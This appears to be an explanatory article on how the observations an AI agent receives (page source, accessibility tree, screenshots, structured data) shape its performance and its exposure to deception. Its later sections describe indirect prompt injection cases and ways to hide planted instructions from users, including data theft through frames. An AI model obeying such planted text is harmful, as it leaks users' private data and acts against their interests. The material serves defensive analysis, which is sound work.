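# How what an agent observes shapes what it can do and how it can be deceived

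## What an agent observes: page source, accessibility tree, pixels and structured data

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, such as a website, a desktop computer, a robot arm or a game. It always observes that thing through a representation that somebody chose. A web page can reach an agent as the code behind the page, the outline that browsers prepare for blind people's screen readers, a picture, or a few named values from a database. These carry different information. A button that is obvious in the picture may have no name in the outline, and the code may contain, in plain text, a sentence that no human visitor can see. The choice of representation therefore affects both how well the agent works and how somebody might fool it.

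An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation that reflects what the action changed, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, use this loop to distinguish an agent from a single model call and from a fixed automation script, which continues regardless of the results of its actions.

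*ANGLER* (2026), for example, is a benchmark that pits web agents against an adaptive attacker. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, the page's address, its own previous action, a text outline of the page with each element numbered, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. It responds with one short command, such as a click on element 12, which the browser carries out before the next step.

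The *state* is the full condition of the environment, including the page, the files on disk and the records on the server. The *observation* is what the agent receives of it at one step, and the *action* is the command it sends back. State and observation often differ. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer use on six platforms, gives the example of a document that looks complete on the screen while the exported file is still wrong. Its scoring programs inspect the saved state and ignore how the screen looks.

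### The formal model

The standard way to write this down is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, whatever happened earlier. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, use a typical version for web agents. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a set O of possible observations, which is the observation space. A transition function T: S × A → S gives the next state. An observation function, call it f: S → O, gives what the agent receives. The remaining parts are a distribution over starting states and a reward R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With i for the user's instruction, step t of the loop is then:

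oₜ = f(sₜ)

aₜ = π(i, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The function π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early and influential collection of self-hosted test websites, defines the policy's inputs as the instruction, the observations so far and the actions so far. The state sₜ is not an input, so the agent learns about the state during the task only through f.

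The website's code determines what a click does, and therefore T, while the agent's builder chooses f. In *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, f returns only a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels and the page's address. Another builder could give an agent the page source of the same site without changing S or T.

Almost any observation function f discards some information about the state. This does no harm if the observation still contains enough to choose a good action, but sometimes two states that call for different actions produce the same observation, which is known as aliasing. Shen and colleagues define success as a function of the final state alone, regardless of what the agent could observe, so an agent that reads a confirmation message and stops has succeeded only if the underlying records are correct.

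Web benchmarks usually treat T and f as deterministic. The general model allows both to be random, which is necessary for robots because a sensor can give two different readings of the same stationary wall.

### One form field, four ways

A single form field shows how far the usual choices of f differ. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, writing as the founder of a company that makes such agents, takes a text box from an online form. Its label is "Total Weight (kg)", and a warning beside it tells the user that the question is required. Cut down to its working parts, the page source looks roughly like this:

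```html
<span>Total Weight (kg)</span>
<span aria-label="Required question">*</span>
<input type="text" aria-describedby="i25" required>
<div aria-hidden="true">Your answer</div>
<div id="i25" role="alert">This is a required question</div>
```

The original is more than 100 lines long, lengthened by nested containers and styling hooks. Page source means the HTML of the page, or the tree of elements (the document object model, DOM) that the browser builds from it. In one sense it is the fullest of the four forms, because it includes hidden elements, developers' comments and the links between parts. Here `aria-describedby="i25"` links the box to the warning, which is in a separate element. The source doesn't include the result of drawing the page. An agent using only the source would have to work through the style sheets as a browser does to find out whether the warning is red or whether a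 pop-up covers the box.

In the accessibility tree, the box and its warning shrink to one line:

```
[39] textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" required focused
     description="This is a required question"
```

MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, explains where such a line comes from. The browser turns the markup into the DOM, then derives a second tree from it for screen readers and similar aids. Each object in this tree can have a name, a description, a role (such as "textbox") and a state (such as "focused"). The browser has already followed the link to i25 and attached the warning's text to the box, so the agent does not have to. The agent's software adds the number 39 as a handle, which the agent includes in its command when it types into the box. The line does not include the box's colour, size or position.

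The accessibility tree can include text that the screen doesn't show and omit text that it does. In this field, the label on the screen ends in an asterisk. The asterisk is marked up with the words "Required question" for screen readers, so those words appear in the tree although a sighted visitor sees only the asterisk. The prompt "Your answer" appears on the screen, but an attribute hides it from assistive software, so the tree omits it. Both differences are harmless and even good practice, but they mean that a page's author can write one thing for sighted visitors and another for the tree.

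In a screenshot, the field appears as a short line of text with an asterisk, a place to type with a faint prompt in it, and a few words of warning nearby. At Weblica's resolution, the screenshot consists of 1280 × 720 × 3 colour values, about 2.8 million, and no label marks any of them as part of a text box. The agent has to recognise the box and then produce the coordinates of a point inside it. Turning an intended action into the right coordinates, or the right element number, is called grounding. The screenshot shows the colour, spacing, overlap and prominence that the designer arranged for human eyes. It leaves out whatever lies below the edge of the window and any property of the box that the browser does not draw. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) introduced an intermediate form for web agents called set-of-marks, a screenshot on which software has drawn a numbered frame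 around every element that the agent can click or type into.

An API, a program interface, might deliver the same question as a record. The field names here are invented:

```json
{"id": "total_weight", "type": "number", "unit": "kg",
 "required": true, "value": null, "error": "missing"}
```

Agents increasingly reach such data through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard under which an application asks a server for its list of tools and receives the list in JSON. A change to the standard that Model Context Protocol records as final lets a tool return any valid JSON and declare the format of its output in advance. The JSON in the example above is more precise than the web page because the unit has its own field and the type is explicit, whereas the box on the page would accept any text. But it omits the layout, the wording and the rest of the form, and it includes the warning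 only because the imagined designer gave it a field. Without the `error` entry, an agent using this interface could not have learned that anything was wrong until the server rejected the form. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a trade-off between explicit meaning and coverage, in which a service can check the arguments of a typed call, while a graphical interface reaches almost any visible control but makes state harder to verify.

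A designer can give an agent two or more representations of the same state, which makes it a hybrid agent. MiniWoB++, for example, is a set of small web exercises. Its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Observation Space*, describes an observation that contains the instruction, the screenshot and a list of the visible elements, each with its position, size, text and colours.

### Action space, harness and memory

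Comparisons between observation spaces often also change something else, most commonly the action space, which is the set of commands the agent can issue. The two do not have to change together, since an agent can read an accessibility tree and still click by coordinates, or look at a picture and click by element number. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop computer, varies only the observation. Every agent gets the same mouse and keyboard commands on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, and observes either a screenshot alone or a screenshot with the accessibility tree.

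Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, changed both at once. Their tasks are small operations on parts of web pages, such as filtering a table. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of them when it received a screenshot with the accessibility tree and clicked by element number, and 48.9% when it received a bare screenshot and had to click by coordinates. No other model they tried fell as far between those two conditions. It is tempting to read the 34 points as the value of the tree's text. But there was also a set-of-marks condition, with no tree text but with numbers to click, and there the model passed 78.5%. Most of the loss, for this model, came with the loss of the marks and the need to aim. (The marks also show which elements one can click at all, so even this is not a perfect separation.)

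The harness is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it governs what the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when a run may stop, among other things. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four conditions for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the model's context, and controls such as limits and checks. Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six components, one of which is the observation interface, so two agents can have the same kind of observation and very different harnesses.

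A harness can also trim an observation before the model receives it. BreakingWeb, the set of test sites in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), comes with a text harness that reduces the accessibility tree to visible elements that the agent can address and click. It also replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts when the conversation would exceed 26,000 tokens (word fragments).

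That summary is the agent's memory, meaning whatever it still has from earlier steps. The formula for π assumes the agent has every past observation, but real agents seldom do. Ishmam and Marino approximate the history by the most recent observation and the agent's own earlier responses, because keeping many whole pages can overflow the model's context or confuse the model. Once such an agent moves on from a page, it keeps only what it wrote about that page.

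Two results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much memory can affect an agent's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off old messages when the record grew too long. The model scored 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then found a wider gap with a newer model. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% when it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 98.6% at the same effort setting when its reasoning persists between requests and the harness condenses long conversations. The lower score was therefore not due to poor perception of the games.

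### Robots and games

The same choice of f arises outside the browser. A robot has internal sensors that measure its joint positions. It usually also has cameras, and often lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Joint positions describe only the robot's own body, not the cup on the table. A camera image shows the cup but does not directly show how far away it is, while lidar measures the distance but does not capture the print on the cup.

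An agent playing a game can observe the machine's memory, which holds exact numbers for a character's position and health; a board state, such as a list of chess pieces and their squares; or the screen. SIMA, a project that Zhu and Cai review, trains one agent to play many three-dimensional games from screen images and language, using only a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only vision. The same model received each frame of ARC-AGI-3 as text, although people play it as a picture.

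### Terms for deception

Besides leaving things out, observations can contain content that someone planted to mislead the agent. Three terms recur in the research on this.

*Indirect prompt injection* is text planted in content that the agent reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent and relies on the user to bring it to the text. Vardanyan recounts a demonstration by the security team of Brave, a browser company, against Perplexity's Comet browser. The user asked for a summary of a page, and text that the user could not see on that page led the agent to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

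A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users into a choice they did not intend, such as a checkout page with paid insurance already ticked. It need not contain instructions or anything false, and the site's owner is usually responsible for it.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack trials in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. If an agent sends the attacker a file in 30 of 200 trials, the rate is 15%. A trial in which the attack only confuses the agent into giving up does not count as a success, even though the user's task is also left unfinished.

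Each of these depends on f. Planted text can affect the agent only if it reaches the agent, and a person watching the same screen may be unable to notice it. This difference is known as the visibility gap. For any representation, we therefore need to ask what the agent can do with it and who can use it to deceive the agent.

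## What an observation must tell the agent, and when more of it hurts

An agent buying a train ticket doesn't need to see the page's advertisements. Leaving something out of an observation matters only if it causes aliasing, where states that call for different actions produce the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way.

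In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) used the term "perceptual aliasing" more broadly, for any case in which an agent internally represents different states of the world the same way. They thought this could help, since merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways makes a task smaller and easier to learn.

### Sufficient observations

An observation is sufficient for a task if, whatever value it takes, some single action is best in every state that could have produced that value. To put this in symbols, let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(a, s) the chance of success after action a in that state. The best that an agent can do with observation function f is

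V(f) = Σₒ maxₐ Σ₍ₛ : f(s) = o₎ p(s) · u(a, s)

The agent picks one action for each observation o, whichever state produced it. An agent that observed the whole state could pick the best action for each state, achieving an expected utility of Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s). The observation is sufficient exactly when the first agent can achieve the same expected utility.

An agent that is still learning may need more than this. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of positions leading to a goal worth 5,000 points, where each extra step from the goal cuts a position's value by a fifth. The positions two and five steps from the goal look identical. The right move is the same in both, so the observation is sufficient for an agent that already knows what to do. But the positions' true values are 4,000 and 2,048, and an agent learning by trial and error gives both a value somewhere in between. It then overrates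 the distant position and learns to step back to it from the next position closer to the goal, and its policy never settles.

### The insurance box

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer without insurance. The seller ticks the insurance box in advance on 30% of checkouts and leaves it empty on the rest. The agent's observation omits the box, but the agent can still switch it on or off by clicking in the right place.

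| Policy | Box ticked (30%) | Box empty (70%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | fails | succeeds | 70% |
| Click the box, then pay | succeeds | fails | 30% |
| Observe the box, click only if ticked | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |

Without the box in its observation, the agent can do no better than 70%. Choosing at random between the first two policies gives between 30% and 70%, and better reasoning does not help, because nothing in the observation distinguishes the two cases. A command that set the box to empty whatever its current position would remove the aliasing, because the same action would then be right on every checkout.

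Memory can recover some of the loss. Suppose an earlier page listed the insurance in two thirds of the cases where the box is ticked. An agent that remembers the page clicks the box in those cases, which are 20% of all checkouts, and pays at once in the rest. It now succeeds 90% of the time.

The agent could also take an extra action to inspect the order, for instance by opening a summary that lists the insurance. Every run would then succeed except those that fail because of the extra step. If that step pushes 5% of runs over their step limit, the success rate is 95%. Inspecting is worthwhile as long as it makes fewer than 30% of runs fail.

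Whitehead and Ballard built a learning agent around such inspections. It worked on simulated piles of coloured blocks and earned a reward for picking up the green one. Its 20-bit input described only two objects at a time in any detail. Six of its 14 commands moved its attention from one block to another without touching the blocks. After each physical action, the agent made four of these attention moves, and its learning rule lowered the estimated value of any view that had led it to expect too much reward. On piles of four blocks, it failed in fewer than 5% of trials by the end of a typical run of 1,000. The method can't recover information that is no longer observable. The same article gives the example of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop, because looking around the bus then won't reveal that it rang.

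### Why more information should never hurt

All this suggests giving the agent as much information as possible, and a well-known theorem supports that. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information by whether one serves a decision-maker better than another in every possible decision. Blackwell's "experiment" is an observation function that may include chance. Experiment B is a *garbling* of experiment A if someone could produce B's result from A's alone, possibly by adding noise, without knowing the true state. For example, an observation with the insurance box deleted is a garbling of the full observation.

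Blackwell proved that if observation B is a garbling of observation A, then A is at least as good as B for every decision. For two possible states, he also proved the converse: if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B is a garbling of A. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with the general result for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extends it to experiments with infinitely many. Observing X and Y together is more informative than observing X alone (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022), so an agent that observes a screenshot and an accessibility tree should do at least as well as one that observes only the screenshot.

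The argument for this is short. Let X be the screenshot and Y the tree. Any rule for acting on X is also a rule for acting on both, namely one that disregards Y. Adding Y therefore only enlarges the set of rules to choose from, provided that disregarding Y costs nothing. To find the best rule in the larger set, the agent must know how probable each pair of X and Y is in each state. Blackwell puts this knowledge into the definition, where an experiment simply is a list of probability distributions, one per state. Finally, the agent must be ideal, meaning that it actually takes the best action for every observation. For any particular screenshot x, it follows that

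Σᵧ p(y | x) · maxₐ E[u | a, x, y] ≥ maxₐ E[u | a, x]

Here E is the expected value. On the left the agent chooses after reading y, and on the right it chooses without it.

Each of the premises can be false. The agent may not be ideal, may not know how the signals arise, or may be unable to ignore them without some loss.

### Agents that use information badly

An example in Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows how a signal can hurt an agent that overreacts to it. The agent can decline a bet and receive nothing, or accept it and gain 20 if a statement is true and lose 30 if it is false. It should accept only if the statement is more than 60% likely, and it starts at 50%. It then receives a signal that should either rule the statement out or raise its probability to 56.25%. An ideal agent declines in both cases, as it would have without the signal. An agent that overreacts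 to the favourable signal and moves to 62.5% accepts the bet in eight cases out of nine, and loses about 1.67 on average over all nine.

Agents that react too little to new information fare better. Whitmeyer notes that they never do worse with a signal than with none, though a more informative signal can leave them worse off than a less informative one. He proves that, within a broad class of rules for updating beliefs, only Bayes' law guarantees that more information never hurts and that it helps in at least one decision.

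An agent's developer often chooses what to show a model that somebody else has already trained. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study a general version of this situation, in which one party gathers data and a fixed rule acts on it. For rules that depend on the data only through the ideal belief, they show that more information is always safe exactly when the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief. Concavity here means that replacing one belief with several sharper ones that average out to it never raises the expected loss. A rule that picks the best action for every belief meets this condition, but other rules can fail it.

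In one experiment, a program chose which parts of a handwritten digit to measure precisely, then passed the measurements to a frozen image classifier. The experiment used two classifiers that differed only in whether their training images had mostly been sharp at the top or at the bottom. A program trained to measure for one classifier gave worse results with the other, especially when precise measurements were scarce.

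### Causal confusion

A learner can also pick up the wrong cue from an accurate observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a driving example. Two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, which means predicting a human driver's actions from recorded images. One network receives images of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

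This rule works very well on the recordings. If the driver holds the brake for 20 frames, the light predicts the action correctly in all but the first. On the road, missing the first frame means the network never starts braking, because the network brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only after the network brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five standard control tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the observation. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's held-out actions with almost no error. But when the networks performed the tasks themselves, those that saw the previous action either needed many more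 demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. In Pong, they scored lower even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

The experimenters planted the misleading cue in these tasks, so the results show that the failure can happen, not how common it is. De Haan and colleagues also cite a more natural case, earlier driving results by Dequan Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), with a wide spread in both cases. This fits causal confusion, but the comparison doesn't rule out other reasons why history might hurt.

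This is consistent with Blackwell, because the brake light is accurate and an ideal agent would know how much to rely on it. But the network learned how the light behaves while an expert drives, and the light behaves differently once the network takes over. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then trying the subsets in the environment and keeping those that earn the most reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, tens of trial episodes recovered most of the lost performance. A different method, which learns by interacting with the environment throughout, was not significantly harmed by the extra cue on the hopping task, but it needed about 1,500 episodes. The problem therefore seems to come from learning from recordings alone.

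*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified the previous action as a common misleading cue for imitators that receive past observations. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), this is why most robot policies trained by imitation still receive only the last frame or two.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a two-armed robot performed with different observations on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without reopening the same one. With only the current observation, the robot succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average. With a regular sample of past frames, it succeeded in 12.8%, and sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper. When a vision-language model picked out a few key moments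 for it, such as the opening of a drawer, success rose to 53.6%.

The history contained what the robot needed, but the demonstrations covered too few of the histories it would encounter on its own. On one task, raw history worked as well as the selected frames once there were enough demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that, with a long enough history, the policies that looked again after every action performed best. A policy given more history needs more data to learn what to ignore, but the extra history is not harmful in itself.

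### The cost of reading

A longer input may make a model perform worse even when the model knows what to ignore. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as filler made the input longer, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs stayed within their advertised limits. It fell even when the filler was blank space, and when the experimenters masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant words.

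The models are older than today's, and the range is too wide to predict the loss for any particular agent. Still, a page's source can be very long, and an agent that needs one line of it may perform worse because of the rest. Having the model first recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that shorter text reduced the loss. This resembles the key frames in the robot experiment, where a small part of the observation is also selected before the agent acts.

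### When someone else writes the signal

In the checkout example, the observation could also include a line of text, written by the seller, that states whether the order includes insurance. If every seller is honest, the agent succeeds every time. But suppose a share q of sellers reverse the line, so that it reads "no insurance" when the box is ticked and "insurance included" when it is empty. An agent that trusts the line pays for insurance at all of these sellers. Its success rate is then 1 − q, which is below the original 70% when q exceeds 30%.

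An ideal agent that knew q would avoid this by trusting the line if q were below 30%, ignoring it between 30% and 70%, and doing the opposite of what it suggested above 70%. Its success would never fall below 70%, consistent with Blackwell's theorem. But sellers who can adapt to the agent can keep q between 30% and 70%, where the line is useless. The agent can still guarantee itself 70% success by ignoring the line, so an ideal agent neither gains nor loses from a signal that its opponents completely control. An agent can do worse than 70% if it misjudges q or cannot help being influenced by what it reads.

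Economists study a milder case called Bayesian persuasion, which Iqbal and Rainforth discuss as related to their own problem. The sender designs the signal in its own interest but, unlike someone who hides text in a web page, commits to the design before the receiver acts.

*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) considers a hostile party who knows how an agent updates its beliefs and designs the choices put before it. The hostile party can make the agent's expected loss as large as it likes if the agent overreacts to information, but cannot exploit an agent that underreacts. Because the hostile party controls the options and not the signal, the model fits a seller designing a manipulative checkout better than an outsider planting text. The result still suggests that some reluctance to act on new information is a useful defence.

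Indirect prompt injection is worse than the reversed line in one respect, because planted text can change what a language model is trying to do as well as what it believes about the state. In Blackwell's theory, a signal can change only the agent's beliefs. When the model's goal changes too, as in the attack on the Comet browser, the damage extends beyond the purchase.

In the checkout example, if reading the seller's line causes a share c of runs to fail, an agent that trusts the line succeeds on about 1 − q − c of checkouts, so as a rough rule the line is worth including when q + c is below 30%. A more capable model should have a smaller c, and one that can recognise some of the false lines will lose less to dishonest sellers. The value of q depends on who can write to that part of the observation. On this theory, stronger models should benefit from fuller observations, as they did from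 longer input in one web experiment, but an agent may do better without a channel its opponent controls. In one simulated contest, agents resisted a hostile opponent better when the experimenters hid the opponent from them.

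## Which deceptions can reach an agent

A seller who hides text on a checkout page can steer an agent only if some trace of that text gets into the agent's observation. To make this exact, split the state into two parts, s = (e, c). The attacker controls c, which might be one product review or a whole website, and e is everything else. Let c₀ be what an honest author would have put there and c₁ the deceptive version. The deception *reaches* the agent if, at some step of the task,

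f(e, c₁) ≠ f(e, c₀)

If f involves chance, the comparison is between the probabilities of the possible observations.

If a deception leaves the agent's inputs unchanged at every step, the agent can't respond to it. Its policy π makes the same choices with or without the deception, however capable the model is. An agent can also observe a deception and ignore it, so a lack of response doesn't show that the inputs were unchanged.

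Whether a deception reaches an agent also depends on what the agent does. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, point out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button low on the page, while one that reads the page's structure may receive the same button at once. A note planted low on the page may likewise reach the first agent only after it scrolls, but the second immediately.

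### Adding and omitting

Deception by addition puts something false or manipulative into the observation, such as a planted instruction. Deception by omission misleads the agent by leaving something out. For example, a shop might insert a paid listing, labeled "Advertisement", among its search results. The program that converts the page to text might keep the product's name and price but lose the label, perhaps because the label is a picture. The agent then observes what looks like an ordinary search result, though the shop may not have intended to deceive anyone. Everything in the observation is true, and it contains no suspicious command for the model to refuse.

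Somebody can also harm the user without changing what the agent observes. In the earlier checkout example, the observation omitted the insurance box, so the agent couldn't see that the seller had ticked it, and the user paid for insurance. The remedy here is to add to the observation instead of cutting from it. Cutting a channel protects the agent from whatever an attacker writes there, but it also hides any information there that the agent needs.

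### What the user can see

The visibility gap has four cases, depending on whether the agent observes something and whether a person looking at the same page could notice it.

| | User can see it | User cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent observes it** | A note to AI assistants in the middle of an article | Text in a block that the browser does not display, for an agent that reads the page source |
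| **Agent does not observe it** | A warning in an embedded frame, for an agent whose software drops frames | A comment in the page's code, for an agent that reads screenshots |

The same content can move from one case to another when the representation changes. For instance, the code comment moves to the top right when the agent reads the page source.

Content that only the agent observes is the most troubling, because the user can't catch it. A user who is watching can spot a visible note and stop the agent, or at least work out afterwards why it went wrong. If the note is invisible, the user sees an ordinary page and has no reason to step in. Asking the agent what it read may not help either. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes planting false claims in a document, along with directions that made the agent give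 a harmless summary when the user asked for one. The firm suggests letting users preview the exact text sent to the model, but expects few of them to read a long document carefully.

A user may read a warning on the page that the agent cannot see and assume that the agent has taken it into account.

### Six notes on one page

Suppose a web page about bin collections contains six planted notes. The first is in an HTML comment, and the second is in a block styled so that the browser doesn't display it. The third is white text on a white background, and the fourth is in the description of an image. The fifth is in a one-pixel element marked so that screen readers skip it, and the sixth is in plain view.

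"Extracted text" in the table means the output of a simple program that keeps the text between the page's tags and ignores all styling.

| Planted note | Page source | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | yes | no | no | no |
| Undisplayed block | yes | yes | no | no |
| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Image description | yes | no | yes | no |
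| One-pixel element | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The page source contains all six notes. The extractor drops the comment and the image description because neither is ordinary text on the page. The browser leaves undisplayed blocks out of the accessibility tree, unless a visible element uses one as its name or description, and it leaves out the one-pixel note because of how that note is marked. The tree includes the white text, which is still text to a screen reader, and the image description, which exists for screen readers. The screenshot contains only the visible note, and only if that note is within the window. But if the white text differs slightly in color from the background, it changes the pixels, so by the definition above it reaches the agent, whether or not the model can make it out.

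The extracted text and the accessibility tree each contain notes that the other lacks. Neither is a garbling of the other in Blackwell's sense, so we can't simply call either one the fuller or safer input. Their contents also vary with the software used. For example, some extractors keep image descriptions, and some harnesses trim the tree.

These six notes come from a small test that Saxton ran in September 2026 and published in October as *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026). Saxton put up a fake council page listing collection days and the price of a subscription like those for garden waste (£52 a year), then asked a home-built system of AI agents about the bins. Four of the six notes got through the text extractor, the same four as in the table.

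An attacker needs only one note to reach the agent, and the visible note does so in all four representations. It is therefore better to compare the representations by how many notes reach the agent without being visible to the user than by how many reach it in total. There are five such notes in the page source, three in the extracted text, two in the accessibility tree and none in the screenshot. On an ordinary page, then, someone who wants to deceive a screenshot agent has to do it where a person could notice.

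### From reach to harm

A deception that reaches an agent may still do no damage. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(adopt | reach) × P(complete | adopt)

An agent adopts a deception when it starts acting on it, either by following a planted instruction or by relying on a false or incomplete observation. The agent completes the deception when it reaches the attacker's goal. If a note always reaches the agent, and the agent adopts it 4% of the time and completes it in half of those cases, then 2% of visits end in harm. The formula covers only harm caused by deceiving the agent, so it leaves out cases like the unobserved insurance box.

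In Saxton's test, four notes containing planted instructions reached the agent each time but did no harm. The instructions included running a command, emailing private configuration files to an outside address and telling the user that the subscription was free. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could write files and send email. All three answered correctly, listed the notes as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none.

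In total, there were 12 deliveries and no adoptions. Even if the trials had been independent, which they were not, a true adoption rate as high as 22% would produce this result about one time in 20. Saxton doesn't rely on the model's refusal either, since the next page will be worded differently. Only one part of the system may read web pages, and it has read-only tools. If any part reads a page, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run. This lowers P(complete | adopt) without depending on the model's judgement.

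Which attacks can succeed depends on where data can flow. Trail of Bits distinguishes four flows in a browser with an agent: outside content into the conversation, private data from websites into the conversation, data from the conversation back into websites, and data from the conversation out to the network. An attacker can plant a false belief just by getting outside content into the conversation. To steal what the user has told the agent, the attacker also needs a way to send data out to the network. To steal from the user's other accounts, the attacker needs both of these and an agent that can read those accounts. The firm found that restricting which addresses an agent could open was often not enough, because ordinary lookups could also leak data.

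An attacker can keep rewording a note until some model adopts it, but no wording helps if the note never enters the observation. Later sections report how often such repeated attempts work for text and for pixels. An agent will probably adopt most deceptions by omission, because nothing in the observation would make it suspicious.

### Content from other sites

So far the attacker has had to control the page that the user asked about. But a web page often contains frames, which display content from other websites, such as an advertisement or a payment form. The browser's *same-origin policy* stops content from one site from reading or changing content from another, so an advertisement in a frame can't read the news page around it. An agent that receives the page and the advertisement as one observation has no such separation between them.

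Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers and browser extensions with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They built test pages on which a woman named Alice lists the animals she likes, and they put different animals in different parts of each page. For example, if the outer page mentioned cats and the frame mentioned horses, an answer of "cats and horses" showed that the agent had read the frame. Donkeys appeared only in a hidden element. Whenever an agent failed, they repeated the test at least three more times in a fresh conversation. The results list OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in two rows because they tested it with and without its Agent Mode.

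| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads hidden elements | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | yes | no | after switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes, if logged in | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | no | no | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | yes | yes |
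| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords |

The four setups that read frames from other sites are also the four that can type into a page. These agents are more useful, but they also have both abilities an attacker needs to steal data. A malicious advertisement could tell the agent to copy private text from the surrounding page into a form that the advertiser controls. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft against Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between the outer page and the frame. They worry more about attacks by the frame, because sites that hold secrets usually refuse to appear inside another site's page.

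Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the necessary access, but they found no planted instruction that worked on them. In their test, the user told each agent to do whatever the page specified, and the page asked it to fill in two boxes. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while the other three received the text but refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress that refusing one simple instruction is only weak evidence that an agent would refuse a more sophisticated one. The study also records what the agents did, which may be less than what they could do. A "no" in the table can mean that the software never passes the content to the model, or only that the model declined to use it.

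Firefox shows the user the prompt that it sends, so it was possible to check what the model received. The prompt included the text of the outer page but gave no sign that a frame existed. When asked directly, Copilot answered that nothing suggested the page had any frames. Both agents dropped even frames from the same site. This keeps out a malicious advertisement, but also a warning, a price or a set of terms that the site displays in a frame, so these agents can be deceived by omission. Copilot was, however, the only agent that freely read open tabs from different sites.

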